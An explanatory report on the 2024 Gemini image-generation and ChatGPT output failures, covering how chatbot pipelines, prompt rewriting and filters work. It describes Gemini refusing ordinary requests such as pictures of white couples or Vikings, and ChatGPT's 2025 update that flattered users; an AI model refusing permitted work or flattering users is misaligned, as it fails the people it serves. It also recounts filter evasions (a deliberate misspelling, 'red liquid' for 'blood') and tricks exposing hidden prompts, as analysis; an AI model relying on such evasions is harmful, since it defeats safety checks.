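# The Gemini and ChatGPT Failures of 2024 and What They Show About Chatbot Reliability

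## How a chatbot product is built and where it can fail

Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT are chatbots, programs that answer typed requests in ordinary language. Both failed publicly in the same week of February 2024. Gemini drew racially diverse Nazi-era German soldiers and refused many requests for pictures of white people. ChatGPT answered ordinary questions with nonsense for most of a day.

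The two failures had largely different causes. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", senior vice president Raghavan (2024) wrote in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. OpenAI traced ChatGPT's failure to a software change that made some chips return wrong results. It reported this in *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024), a postmortem, which is a developer's published account of what caused a fault and how it was fixed. Other problems from the period can be compared with these: complaints in the winter of 2023–24 that ChatGPT had grown lazy, strange advice in the AI-written summaries that Google put above its search results in May 2024, and an April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. Telling such cases apart takes some knowledge of how a chatbot product is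 built, because the AI model is only one part of it.

### The model and its fine-tuning

A chatbot is built around a language model, a huge collection of numbers that a computer adjusts by processing large amounts of text until the model predicts well how a passage continues. This stage, called pre-training, leaves the model with grammar, facts and any biases in the text. The model is not yet a chatbot, because it may follow a question with more questions instead of answering it.

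Fine-tuning is further training that shapes a trained model's behavior so that it answers prompts, the text users give it. Google's technical report *Gemini* (2023) describes the steps. Google collects a wide range of prompts and trains the model on good answers to them, some from human experts and some from other models. People then compare several answers to the same prompt, and Google uses their preferences to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers roughly as those people would. Finally, the language model generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the language model more likely to give the kinds of answers that score highly.

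OpenAI trains its models in much the same way. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists what the company rewards, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and explains that the relative weights shape the finished model's behaviour. (Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.) A small change to those weights can therefore affect almost any part of that behaviour. To a user, a fault from pre-training looks like a confident wrong answer or a stereotype, while a fault from fine-tuning seems more like a change of temperament, with the chatbot becoming timid or fawning on one subject after another.

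### What happens to a question

When someone asks ChatGPT why the sky is blue, the product's software sends the model the question along with the earlier turns of the conversation and a system prompt. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions from the developer, placed before the user's text. It might set a role or a tone of voice, as The Decoder explains, or tell the model not to answer certain questions.

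A company can change a system prompt without retraining the model, but a single new line can make the chatbot worse. In April 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, added a line to the system prompt of its programming tool Claude Code that asked for final answers of no more than 100 words unless the task needed more. Anthropic had found no harm in several weeks of internal testing. It then ran a broader set of tests, found a 3% drop on one of them, and removed the line four days after releasing it, according to its report *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. When a system prompt is at fault, users notice that the chatbot's manner changes abruptly or that it follows a rule in situations where the rule makes no sense.

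Safety filters check the question before it reaches the model and the answer before it reaches the user. Many of them are classifiers, models that only sort material into allowed and forbidden. If a filter is too loose, the user may see something harmful. If it is too strict, the user gets a false refusal, which means the system mistakes a harmless request for a harmful one and declines it. Fine-tuning can also cause false refusals, since it teaches the model itself to decline some requests, and it is hard to tell from the outside whether a refusal came from a filter or the model.

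The software also splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each one to a number so the model can compute with it. "Sky" might be a single token, while a rare chemical name might need five or six. The model takes in the full sequence of numbers and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The sky is blue because", the word "sunlight" would get a much higher probability than "trombone".

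The software then samples, meaning it chooses the next token at random according to the probabilities the model assigns. It adds that token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until the model produces a token that marks the end. It converts the numbers back into words as it goes, which is why answers appear on the screen bit by bit. Because the choice is random, the same question can get two different answers on two tries, and a single good answer in a test is weak evidence about the next one. A bad early choice can also lead to further errors, because the model predicts each new token from the text so far.

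All this arithmetic runs on graphics chips in data centres, using small programs called inference kernels. On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT's kernels returned incorrect results in certain chip configurations, and the model "chose slightly wrong numbers", in OpenAI's words. Users see a fault in this serving layer as garbled text or no text at all. OpenAI's *Elevated errors for ChatGPT* (2025) reports that on 19 February 2025 a misconfigured internal experiment flooded the company's servers with traffic, and many users got blank replies for about an hour and a half.

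Some serving faults are harder to notice. In August and early September 2025, three separate infrastructure bugs intermittently made Claude's answers worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) points to the difficulty of running one service on three different hardware platforms. Users had their own theories, and Anthropic felt it had to say that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load (quoted in Willison, 2025).

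Half a year later people again complained that Claude had got worse, but this time the serving layer was fine. Besides the line in the system prompt, Anthropic found a bug in the software around the model. When a user came back after an hour away, that software should have cleared the model's older reasoning once. Instead it kept clearing it at every turn, so Claude seemed forgetful and repetitive. Code reviews and automated tests had missed the bug. A fault in almost any layer can make a chatbot seem worse to users, and only the developer has the records to identify which layer is responsible.

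### What happens to a request for a picture

Chatbots usually use a second model to make pictures. In early 2024 ChatGPT used DALL·E 3, and the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), the safety document OpenAI released with that model, describes the process. The chat model can refuse a request outright. Classifiers also check the conversation, and blocklists catch particular words and names. If the request passes these checks, the chat model rewrites it and sends the new version to DALL·E 3, which makes the picture. Another set of classifiers then inspects the picture and may block it before the user sees it.

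Most users don't know about prompt rewriting, a step in which software changes or expands their request before the image model receives it. The software does this because people type very little. In *Rendering misrepresentation*, Baum and Villasenor (2024) asked DALL·E 3 for a banana, and the software turned the request into a description of a ripe, whole, unpeeled banana on a white background. Google offers a similar tool for its Imagen models and leaves it on by default for some versions. Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* shows a one-line request for a raccoon in formal clothes expanded into a paragraph with a tuxedo, a bow tie and directions for the brushwork.

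Developers can also use rewriting to correct bias. In an early trial, OpenAI found that the people in DALL·E 3's images were mostly white, young and female, so it tuned the rewriting to describe a wider variety of people. When Baum and Villasenor entered the prompt "a group of rich people" in the spring of 2024, the rewriting step changed it to "a diverse group of elegantly dressed people". When they entered only "rich people", the rewritten prompt didn't mention diversity. The words "a group of" seemed to trigger the addition.

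OpenAI warned in 2023 that automatic rewriting may alter the meaning of a prompt. Early versions sometimes added people to scenes that had none, or gave human attributes to things that were not human. When rewriting goes wrong, the picture contains something the user didn't ask for or contradicts the request. The user cannot tell why unless the product displays the rewritten text.

The rewritten prompts can also show that the rewriting step did not cause a failure. Baum and Villasenor asked for "a successful person" twenty times and got twenty young men who appeared to be white. None of the rewritten prompts mentioned ethnicity, gender or age, so the stereotype came from the image model.

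Filters on pictures have the same trade-off as filters on text: blocking more forbidden requests also means refusing more acceptable ones. When OpenAI (2025) tested the image generator in its GPT-4o model, letting the chat model refuse requests stopped more forbidden pictures, but the score for avoiding false refusals fell from 0.941 to 0.856. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, describes much the same layout, with refusals before the image model and checks on the model's input and output.

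### Testing, releasing and taking back

Developers look for faults before release mainly with evaluation sets, which are fixed collections of prompts with rules for scoring the answers. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI took prompts from early users and had GPT-4 write more, then used classifiers to score the rewritten prompts or the finished pictures. Because the prompts stay the same, developers can compare one version with the next. Of the prompts OpenAI wrote to provoke forbidden pictures from ChatGPT Images 2.5, 1.09% got one past the main model's filters, compared with 1.64% for its predecessor. That difference could be due to chance.

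Red-teaming is less orderly, with testers trying whatever they can think of to make a system misbehave. Testers of early versions of DALL·E 3 got round the filters by asking for "red liquid" instead of "blood", which the filters might have blocked. Developers can then add what red-teamers find to an evaluation set, as OpenAI did with red-team conversations for its GPT-4o image generator. OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to a new model for a while, in sessions it calls "vibe checks".

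Developers can also take precautions during the release itself. In a staged rollout, the developer releases a change to a small share of users first and watches for faults. OpenAI runs a similar trial called an A/B test, in which it gives a small number of users the new model and compares their ratings and habits with everyone else's. If something goes wrong after release, the developer can return the product to its previous version, which is called a rollback. In April 2025, OpenAI needed about 24 hours to roll back its flattering update, and it edited the system prompt the night before to limit the harm in the meantime. A developer can also switch off a single feature, as Google did in February 2024 when it stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people but kept the rest of the product running.

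### Three meanings of "reliable"

Engineers who run websites mostly use "reliability" to mean that the service is up. ChatGPT fell short of that on 13 February 2024, a week before it began giving nonsensical answers, when errors affected it for about three and a half hours, according to OpenAI's *Elevated errors across multiple API endpoints and ChatGPT* (2024). Users more often mean that the answers are true and the pictures accurate. Reliability can also mean that a chatbot behaves as its developer intended.

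A chatbot often meets one of these standards while failing another. On the evening of 20 February, ChatGPT was up and responding to questions, but the text it returned was useless. Declining to draw a white family is not a factual error, but Google did not want Gemini to do it. Intended behaviour can also be a poor choice. In March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code to make it faster. The setting worked as designed, but users disliked the results, and the company reversed the change a month later.

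Raghavan's apology for Gemini mixes two of the meanings. Its warnings that Gemini "may not always be reliable" and that all language models sometimes get things wrong are about correctness. The images of soldiers resulted from tuning that Google had chosen and had not tested on enough cases, rather than from random error, so the apology's other line, "This wasn't what we intended", fits them better.

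### February 2024

Google was in a hurry to catch up. Tom's Guide pointed out in *Forget ChatGPT and DALL-E* that ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot could already make pictures when Google's chatbot gained the ability. A week later, Google began selling a $19.99-a-month version that it called the most preferred chatbot in blind comparisons. *Google banishes Bard chatbot for AI rebrand as Gemini* (Liedtke, 2024) reports that the heads of Google and Microsoft each insisted that theirs was the best.

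- 1 February: Google adds image generation to its chatbot Bard, a date that Google's *Gemini Pro in Bard now available in MENA along other features* (2024) fixes.
- 8 February: Google renames Bard Gemini and launches the paid version, as Hsiao (2024), in *Bard becomes Gemini*, announced.
- 20–21 February: ChatGPT produces nonsense from Tuesday evening, US Eastern time, until OpenAI reports a fix on Wednesday morning, according to Gizmodo.
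- 22 February: Google pauses Gemini's images of people, the date in Android Central's *Google explains what went wrong with Gemini's AI image generation*.

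## Gemini's images of people, February 2024

On Tuesday 20 February 2024, less than three weeks after Google's chatbot began making pictures, a former Google employee complained on X that it was "embarrassingly hard to get Google Gemini to acknowledge that white people exist". The user had asked for pictures of British, Australian, German and American women, according to B&T's *Google’s AI Image Generator Under Fire For “Historically Inaccurate” Images*, and most or all of the women in the results appeared to be people of colour. Another post that day showed Gemini's pictures of a German soldier from 1943, according to Fortune (2024). Of the four soldiers pictured, one was white, one was Black and two were women of colour, according to an AFP report in the Manila Bulletin, *Google rows back AI image tool after WWII gaffe* (2024).

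Other users asked Gemini for images of people from other periods. The Washington Post's *Google takes down Gemini AI image generator* (2024) describes a viral post in which the prompt "a portrait of a Founding Father of America" produced a Native American man in a headdress, a Black man, an Asian man and a fourth man with darker skin, all in colonial dress. A request for a Viking produced a non-white man and a Black woman, and a request for a pope produced an Indian woman and a Black man. Asking for accuracy didn't help. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) quotes one user who found that it made the Founding Fathers even less accurate.

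Gemini also refused many requests that mentioned white people. It drew Chinese and Black couples but not white ones, according to a New York Times report in the Bangkok Post, *Google stops AI from creating human images after inaccuracies*. Its on-screen message was that it was "unable to generate images of people based on specific ethnicities and skin ...", although it did so for the other couples. Gemini also refused to draw a white drill rapper, on the grounds that the music has its roots in particular communities, then drew a female drill rapper with a Glock. *The Gemini Incident Continues* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2024) includes that example and many refusals in text.

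Gemini also refused at first to draw the soldiers. It did so only after the user misspelled "soldier" as "solidier". According to Engadget's *Google pauses Gemini’s ability to generate people after overcorrecting for diversity*, the misspelling was deliberate, to get past the filters. Google had evidently tried to block pictures of Nazi-era soldiers altogether.

Screenshots on X are a poor guide to how often an error occurs, because people post strange results rather than ordinary ones. Reporters who tested Gemini got mixed results. Adi Robertson of The Verge asked for "an American woman" and got a set that included two white-looking women, and a request for the Founding Fathers returned almost only white men. But a request for a US senator from the 1800s returned pictures that Gemini described as "diverse", including what looked like Black and Native American women. The first woman to serve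 in the Senate, who was white, did so in 1922. A colleague also got the 1943 soldiers, with the same fault, from the mobile app, while the desktop version refused the request. Robertson reported these results on 21 February in *Google apologizes for ‘missing the mark’ after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis*.

A Washington Post reporter made six requests about modern life, including ones for a teacher, an engineer and a gay couple, and all six produced pictures of white people. So other people could reproduce the faults, but not with every request. Some of the variation would have come from chance. Google may also have been changing the system while the reporters were using it, since it promised on the Wednesday to improve historical pictures "immediately".

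In its first statement, that Wednesday, Google said that showing a wide range of people was "generally a good thing" for a product with users around the world, but admitted that Gemini was "missing the mark here". Jack Krawczyk, who led the product, wrote that Google would keep varying the people in open-ended requests, such as a person walking a dog, and would tune the system further for historical requests. By then Elon Musk and the psychologist Jordan Peterson were sharing the pictures with their large followings. On Thursday morning, 22 February, when one of the images was on the front page of the New York Post, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people. It said it would release an improved version "soon", and did so in August.

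### The bias Google was trying to correct

An image model learns from pictures and captions, mostly scraped from American and European websites, and it tends to produce the kind of picture those sites most often pair with a word. This exaggerates the pattern in the data. If 70% of the pictures captioned "doctor" show men, a model that always draws the most typical doctor will draw a man every time.

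An image model's pictures can be further from reality than its training data. When The Washington Post tested Stable Diffusion XL, a freely available image model, every picture of a person receiving social services showed a non-white person, and most had dark skin. Yet 63% of Americans who receive food stamps are white and 27% are Black. The newspaper's prompt "a productive person" produced only pictures of white people, nearly all of them men.

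Google had its own reasons to worry. In 2015 its Photos app labelled a picture of two Black people as gorillas. Google responded by blocking the label, and it was still blocked nine years later. Early prototypes of Gemini's image generator also produced racial stereotypes, according to Android Authority's *Here's the controversial origin story of Gemini, complete with lots of racism* (2025), which summarises an investigation by Wired.

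Variety also has a practical benefit, apart from avoiding embarrassment. A chatbot usually has no information about who is asking or what sort of person they have in mind, so four pictures of four different people are more likely to include one that suits the request. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* makes this argument. Raghavan makes much the same one, saying that someone who asks for a picture of football players probably doesn't want players of only one ethnicity.

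Developers could try to reduce the bias in the image model itself by choosing better training pictures or by fine-tuning the model. Both are expensive because the training sets contain billions of captioned images. Rewriting the user's prompt costs very little and leaves the model unchanged.

### How DALL·E varied its pictures

OpenAI had been doing this since July 2022, when it announced a change to DALL·E 2, the predecessor of the model in ChatGPT. The change applied to prompts that described a person without giving a race or gender, such as "firefighter". OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* reports that users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. That figure doesn't measure whether the variety suited the request.

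OpenAI did not explain the method at first, but users worked it out. Richard Zhang, a researcher at Adobe, gave DALL·E 2 the unfinished prompt "a person holding a sign that says". It drew a Black woman holding a sign that read "BLACK". A similar prompt produced a woman whose sign read "FEMALE", and another produced a man above the caption "BLACK MALE". The software had evidently added words to the end of the prompt, and the image model had drawn them as the text of the sign. Image models of that time rarely produced readable words that were not in the prompt, so the results were good evidence of the added words. New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022) reported that OpenAI then confirmed to the magazine that it added a race and gender to "underspecified" prompts, choosing them "with weights based on the world's population".

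The prompts "a firefighter", "a pope" and "a German soldier in 1943" don't state a race or gender. A rule that only checks for missing words would add an ethnicity to all three. To leave the soldier unchanged, the software has to account for how much can be inferred about his appearance from the year and the army.

For DALL·E 3, OpenAI used GPT-4, a language model with extensive historical knowledge, to rewrite prompts, with instructions to change them only where they were vague about people. OpenAI tested separately whether the system changed the prompts it should and which races and genders it added. Early versions still went too far. Given a prompt about a palace of golden potatoes with tiny potato kings, the system added a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman with freckles, standing among the potato citizens. In another case, changing "an elderly gentleman" in a park to "an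 elderly Japanese gentleman" unintentionally changed the blurred scenery behind him as well.

OpenAI scored several designs on how well they followed its guidelines for rewriting prompts. The scores are useful only for comparing the designs with each other. The original instructions scored 60.8, improved instructions scored 64.0, and adding a second model to rewrite the prompt again raised the score to 77.1. OpenAI released the version that scored 64.0 because the second model would have made the product slower and more complicated.

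### The reported pipeline inside Gemini

Google has published nothing comparable about Gemini. The most detailed account comes from Mike Solana, in *Google's Culture of Fear*, an article for the online outlet Pirate Wires based on interviews with Google employees. None of the employees is named. Solana is also openly hostile to Google's diversity policies, which the article calls "lunacy", and the interviews came from staff who were "eager to speak" about the company's troubles. This is a reason for caution about the article's portrait of Google. The technical description is more specific, and some of it can be compared with other evidence. According to Solana, a request for a picture went through these steps:

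1. The user types the request, and Gemini recognises that it calls for a picture.
2. Gemini passes the request to a smaller language model, which exists only to rewrite prompts for diversity.
3. The smaller model sends the rewritten prompt to the image model. This is a diffusion model, which makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing it bit by bit until the result matches a description.
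4. Before any drawing starts, a check compares the prompt with safety rules on such things as self-harm, children and real people.
5. The image model makes the pictures, a second check looks for violations of the same rules, and the user sees whatever passes.

Google had earlier used a third language model to help train the small one. It gave the third model a statement on diversity several pages long and had it generate examples, then trained the small model on them with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute, adjusting a small set of added numbers and leaving the original model unchanged. Google presumably did this for speed, since the small model could learn to behave as if it had been given the statement without having to process it for every picture.

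Solana follows the request "show me an auto mechanic" through the steps. The small model turns it into a list of descriptions, such as an Asian mechanic in overalls laughing, an African American woman holding a wrench, and a Native American mechanic in a hard hat. All of them pass the safety checks. The user gets several plausible pictures of mechanics, which would satisfy most people.

The article doesn't give a rewritten prompt for "a German soldier in 1943", but the same steps suggest what one would look like. Like the request for a mechanic, this one names an occupation and doesn't mention race. A rewriting model that had seen few examples about the past would probably handle both the same way, producing a prompt for something like a Black man in a German uniform of 1943 and an Asian woman in another. The image model would draw what the prompt described. The pictures would then pass the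 safety checks, which cover self-harm and real people but not anachronisms. The four soldiers that users saw fit this explanation well, including the white one, because a model that varies ethnicity will sometimes choose white.

There is some independent evidence for the rewriting step. In February 2024, users reported that Zhang's trick worked on Gemini. One asked for a historically accurate medieval English king "with a sign that says" and got a picture of a king whose sign read "black african". Ars Technica's *Google’s hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024) mentions another user who claimed to have gotten Gemini to describe its hidden instructions. This is weaker evidence, because chatbots can invent such descriptions, although Ars Technica found this one consistent with how system prompts work.

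Margaret Mitchell, a former co-leader of Google's Ethical AI team, suggested two possible mechanisms to The Washington Post. Google might have added ethnic terms to prompts, or Gemini might have made more pictures than it needed, perhaps ten, and shown the four with the darkest-skinned people. The signs are evidence for the first mechanism, because sorting finished pictures cannot put the word "african" on a sign. Sorting would also work only if the image model drew Black medieval kings from an unaltered prompt, and image models rarely depart from the usual type. None of this confirms the rest of Solana's account, such as the number of models or how Google trained them.

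Solana also reports that people warned the Gemini team about "overdiversification" before launch, and that the team knew the system was making even harmless results much worse. Solana again attributes this to "people close to the project" and doesn't say who gave the warning, when, or with what example pictures. The account is plausible, since anyone who asked for a few historical figures would have had a fair chance of seeing the problem, but nobody has confirmed it on the record.

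### Google's explanation and its gaps

Raghavan's post of Friday 23 February gave two causes. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people without allowing for requests where a range makes no sense. The model had also become "way more cautious than we intended" over time and mistaken harmless prompts for sensitive ones. Raghavan added that in the repaired version, someone who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should get exactly that.

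The first cause explains the images of popes, Vikings, senators and soldiers, and it is consistent with the reported pipeline. It describes an overcorrection, a fix for one bias that produces errors in the opposite direction. But "tuning" is vague. It could mean fine-tuning a rewriting model, as Solana describes, or only editing a system prompt, which is how OpenAI used the word for DALL·E 3. Raghavan doesn't mention prompt rewriting.

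The explanation works less well for the pictures that started the row. A range of American women would include white women, probably many. If the former employee's screenshots were typical, the tuning failed to produce the range it was meant to produce, even for an ordinary modern request, and an exception for historical requests would not have fixed that. Robertson's results for the same prompt did include white women, which suggests that the screenshots were extreme examples.

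The second cause fits some of the refusals. Gemini would not draw Vikings for one reporter at The Verge or an American president from the 1800s for another, and neither request is dangerous. But general caution should have made Gemini refuse every kind of couple, and it refused to draw white couples while drawing Chinese and Black ones. Something in the system treated the word "white" differently. This could have happened by accident, for instance if the examples of racist requests used in training mentioned white people more often than anyone else, or it could have followed from an instruction. Raghavan says Google did not want Gemini to refuse to show any particular group, which rules out the refusals as policy but doesn't explain how they arose.

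The reported pipeline does not explain the refusals either, because none of the checks Solana lists concerns the race of the person in the picture. If the description is complete, the chat model refused the requests before the rewriting began.

The phrase "over time" is also puzzling, because a finished model grows more cautious only if somebody trains it further, edits its instructions or tightens a filter. Raghavan doesn't say which of these happened, or whether it was before the launch or during the three weeks when the feature was public. If it happened after the launch, even sound tests from January could have missed it.

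The larger omission in Raghavan's post is how Google failed to notice that things had gone so far wrong. AP's *Google says its AI image generator would sometimes overcompensate for diversity* called the post a "partial explanation", and Mowshowitz called it "highly disingenuous", mainly because of this omission. The promise of "extensive testing" before any relaunch implies that there had been too little, as Google's co-founder Sergey Brin soon said outright. If Solana's sources are right about the reported warning, somebody had found the fault and Google released the product anyway, which would be a different kind of failure.

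### Competing diagnoses of the engineering

Dave Willner, who had recently headed trust and safety at OpenAI, thought the problem "solvable" but laborious. A system has to depict history accurately and also show that not every chief executive today is a white man. Willner told Platformer that the people doing this work at Google "probably weren't given resources" to do it correctly "in the time available".

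Willner's "probably" matters because he was judging from outside. Google was certainly in a hurry, but one of Solana's sources, described as close to the safety system, said the team spent "probably half of our engineering hours" on diversity. If that is even roughly true, the team had plenty of engineering time for adding variety but spent too little of it on deciding when to leave a prompt alone. Both accounts could still be right, since the team could have spent that much time on diversity and still been rushed.

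In an article for Time, Mitchell argues that Google designed the tool with a "one size fits all" approach when it should have listed the foreseeable uses and handled each separately. These uses include pictures of the past and open requests for a teacher or a mechanic. Before changing a request, the system would work out whether the user wanted history or variety, and whether the request was ambiguous or malicious. The request for the soldier would then reach the image model unchanged, while a request for a mechanic would still produce a variety of people.

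Mitchell gives Google credit for foreseeing that an image model would show too many white people in neutral or flattering scenes. The article also suggests that Google gave too little power to staff who are good at anticipating uses, though its argument about design doesn't depend on this. Mitchell describes the suggestion as a guess, and it comes from someone Google had fired after a dispute over a report on the risks of language models.

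Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who is critical of the field of AI ethics, found the system Mitchell proposed "eminently reasonable" but objected that Google had built something else. In Mowshowitz's view, Gemini showed a range of people whatever the request, even when this overrode what users had plainly asked for, so anyone who understood the rule should have expected the results. Users could get the images of popes and Founding Fathers without a clever trick, though the soldier took a misspelling. Mowshowitz also doubts that sorting requests by use would settle everything, because the system would still need a default for open-ended requests, and people disagree about whether that default should be the world as it is or as they would like it to be.

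The mathematician Cathy O'Neil goes further in mathbabe's *Google's mistake with Gemini* (2024), arguing that no single rule can apply fairness "at scale". O'Neil compares this to credit scores. Using one to set the interest rate on a loan may be fair, but using one to decide how many weeks of unemployment insurance somebody gets after breaking a leg is very different. If O'Neil is right, the exception for historical prompts that Krawczyk promised and Ars Technica suggested would only move the errors elsewhere. Baum and Villasenor give an example that isn't historical, saying that street scenes in Reykjavik and Tokyo should each show the people who live there.

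Others thought the whole industry shared the problem. Albergotti (2024) argues in *Google's AI problems expose deeper industry dilemma* that these models are so large and complex that controlling their output precisely is extremely hard. Meta's image generator also drew racially diverse Founding Fathers. DALL·E 3's prompt rewriting often failed in the opposite way, by producing too little diversity. When Baum and Villasenor asked for "a group of rich people", it added the word "diverse" to the prompt, but slightly fewer than half of the twenty pictures showed any real variety.

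The difficulty explains why every company makes some mistakes of this kind, but not why Google's appeared on such simple requests. Four months before Gemini could generate images, OpenAI had published the condition under which it rewrote prompts and reported testing whether the right prompts were changed. Ars Technica credits OpenAI with mostly avoiding Google's situation after much trial and error. The evidence therefore favours Mitchell and Mowshowitz's shared view that Gemini varied the people in its images without an adequate check on context. Willner offers an explanation for why Google left out that check, but only Google's records could confirm or refute it.

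### Two complaints of harm

The pictures angered people for different reasons. The first complaint was that Gemini erased white people. "You straight up refuse to depict white people," Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, told Google on X. The best evidence for this complaint is that Gemini refused to draw white couples but drew other couples. Some accounts claimed a deliberate plot, and at least one used a coded antisemitic reference to say who was behind it, as Robertson noted. Phan's *Black Nazis, Asian Vikings & the white paranoia that haunts generative AI* treats the accusation of anti-white bias as part of a wider culture of paranoia. That may describe the plot theories, but the refusals to draw white couples are harder to dismiss.

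The second complaint was that Gemini had produced images of people of colour in Nazi uniforms. The New York Times led its report with those pictures and the worry that AI would add to misinformation while it "struggles with issues around race". Mowshowitz accused the newspaper of turning a story about a system that refused to show white people into one about unfairness to people of colour. According to Solana, the Gemini team itself had come to see the soldiers as a more serious problem than the missing white people. Like the rest of Solana's article, that claim relies on anonymous sources.

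Robertson raised a related objection to the images of senators. Showing Black and Native American women in the Senate of the 1800s hides the fact that the country kept them out, so a feature meant to counter discrimination obscured past discrimination.

Some of the images were less absurd than critics thought. The Washington Post pointed out that several cardinals then considered possible successors to Pope Francis were Black men from African countries, and that archaeologists have found evidence of Black people in Viking-era Britain. B&T noted that some German army units had non-white soldiers. These facts make a few of the images possible, but the images were still not sensible answers to a general request, and none of these facts supports the image of a female pope.

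The two complaints are compatible. One user who posted the images of German soldiers defended the aim of showing diversity "in certain cases" and objected only that Gemini wasn't doing it "in a nuanced way".

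## Measuring and repairing the image fault

An image generator could answer both complaints about Gemini by varying the people it shows when a request leaves their appearance open, and depicting them accurately when history or the user's own words determine how they should look. When Google switched off Gemini's pictures of people in February 2024, the public evidence on whether any product could do both was mostly screenshots and reporters' spot checks. Researchers have since built benchmarks to test this, and Google has restored the feature with a new image model.

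### The same fault at Meta and Adobe

On 1 March 2024, eight days after Google's pause, Meta's Imagine, an image generator built into Instagram and Facebook messages, was still making the same kind of mistake. Axios' *Meta AI creates ahistorical images, like Google Gemini* (2024) reports that a request for a group of popes produced Black popes, and "a group of people in American colonial times" produced Asian women. A request for professional American football players produced only women, a result that was neither accurate nor varied.

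In April, Mia Sato, a reporter at The Verge, found the opposite fault in Imagine. Sato asked dozens of times for an Asian man with a white woman and nearly always got two Asian people, according to VentureBeat. Imagine had put Asian women in colonial America unasked, yet it usually failed to show an Asian man with a white woman when asked. A single "diversity" dial turned up too far, which is how Axios had described the problem at AI companies, doesn't explain both results.

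Adobe's image generator, Firefly, had the fault too. Albergotti (2024), in *Adobe Firefly repeats the same AI blunders as Google Gemini*, tried prompts like those that had caused Gemini's errors. Firefly drew Black soldiers fighting for Nazi Germany, Black men and women at the constitutional convention of 1787, and Black Vikings. When Albergotti asked for a comic-book character who was an old white man, only one of the four pictures matched the request. The others showed a Black man, a Black woman and a white woman. An Adobe customer had complained of almost the same thing in May 2023, nine months before Gemini's trouble. Adobe responded that Firefly "isn't meant for generating photorealistic depictions of real or historical events" and that these images were "inadvertently off base".

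Albergotti took Firefly's results as further evidence that the fault was not peculiar to Google. The companies differ in many other ways. Adobe trained Firefly on stock, openly licensed and public-domain pictures, while Meta used public pictures from Facebook and Instagram. Adobe has also never had Google's reputation for employee activism. Ben Thompson, whom Albergotti quotes for the opposing view, blames Google's culture. Culture may affect how much a company wants variety, but it is a poor explanation for an error that three such different companies made. It is more likely that all three tried to vary the people in their pictures and took too little account of context.

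Gemini's refusals are harder to explain as an industry-wide problem and may have had a cause specific to Google. Firefly mostly ignored the word "white", and Imagine blocked prompts containing "Nazi" or "slave", but neither article describes another product that, like Gemini, drew Chinese couples and refused to draw white ones.

### The first measurement

In *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) made the first systematic attempt to measure how often a model gets history wrong and how many of its errors come from an instruction to be diverse, which spot checks can't show. They had GPT-4o propose historical events and groups of people who took part in them. They then retrieved Wikipedia passages about those people and had GPT-4o label from them which races or genders were present. This produced 756 cases, 600 of them about race.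 Two people checked a sample of 130 and judged about 93% of the labels correct.

The researchers then asked DALL·E 3 and an older version of Stable Diffusion to draw the people in each case. They made each request twice, first as written, then with an added phrase asking for diversity. The program FairFace sorted every face in the pictures into one of seven racial groups.

Their most useful measure is involved-group accuracy, which checks each picture against seven groups. A picture is right about a group if it shows one that took part or leaves out one that didn't. Suppose everyone at an assembly was white, and the picture shows white, Black and East Asian people. The picture is right about white people and the four groups it leaves out, but wrong about the other two, so it scores five out of seven, or 71%. The final figure is the average score over all the pictures.

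| What DALL·E 3 received | Involved-group accuracy, race |
|---|---|
| The plain request | 64.9% |
| The request and a diversity instruction | 56.6% |
| The same, after a language model was told to "think step by step" | 64.8% |
| The same, with facts a language model recalled | 66.1% |
| The same, with facts retrieved from Wikipedia | 68.6% |

DALL·E 3 got about two and a half of the seven groups wrong in an average picture, and the diversity instruction raised that to three. A second wording of the instruction had nearly the same effect. Stable Diffusion's accuracy fell too, from 63.7% to 60.8% or 58.6%, depending on the wording.

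In the last row of the table, the system looked up who had taken part and added that to the prompt, and the pictures were more accurate than with no diversity instruction at all. Reasoning without looking up the facts was less reliable. In some cases the language model correctly inferred that only men had taken part, but its plan still changed this because of the diversity instruction.

The differences between the accuracy levels are more reliable than the levels themselves. A generated face has no ancestry, so the labels from the classifier, FairFace, can only be checked against how people describe the face, and the two often differ. In *FACT-OR-FAIR* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025), three people labeled 100 generated pictures, and FairFace's label for race differed from the majority's 19.6% of the time. One misread face in a picture of a crowd can add a group that isn't there, so some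 of DALL·E 3's errors were probably the classifier's. But the same classifier scored every row, so it is unlikely to account for the drop of eight percentage points.

Wan and colleagues could not test Gemini because Google had turned the feature off. Their results show how DALL·E 3 responds to a diversity instruction that ignores context. Gemini's rewriting step reportedly did something similar, but the results don't measure how often Gemini itself went wrong.

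### Whether accuracy and variety conflict

Huang and colleagues tested whether a model can have both qualities. They collected 19 statistics about the United States, such as rates of homelessness, unemployment and volunteering, and wrote two kinds of request about each. Factual requests define a statistic and ask for a portrait of a person representing the highest or lowest rate, so the correct portrait shows a member of the group with that rate. Everyday requests ask, for example, for "someone who is most likely to engage in shoplifting in a supermarket", and for these the researchers want no group to predominate.

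The factuality score is the share of factual requests the model answers correctly. The fairness score combines two measures. The first, evenness, is 1 when all groups appear equally often and 0 when only one appears. The second compares the people a model draws for "highest" with those it draws for "lowest", and is 1 when the mix of groups is the same in both. If either measure is 1, the fairness score is perfect.

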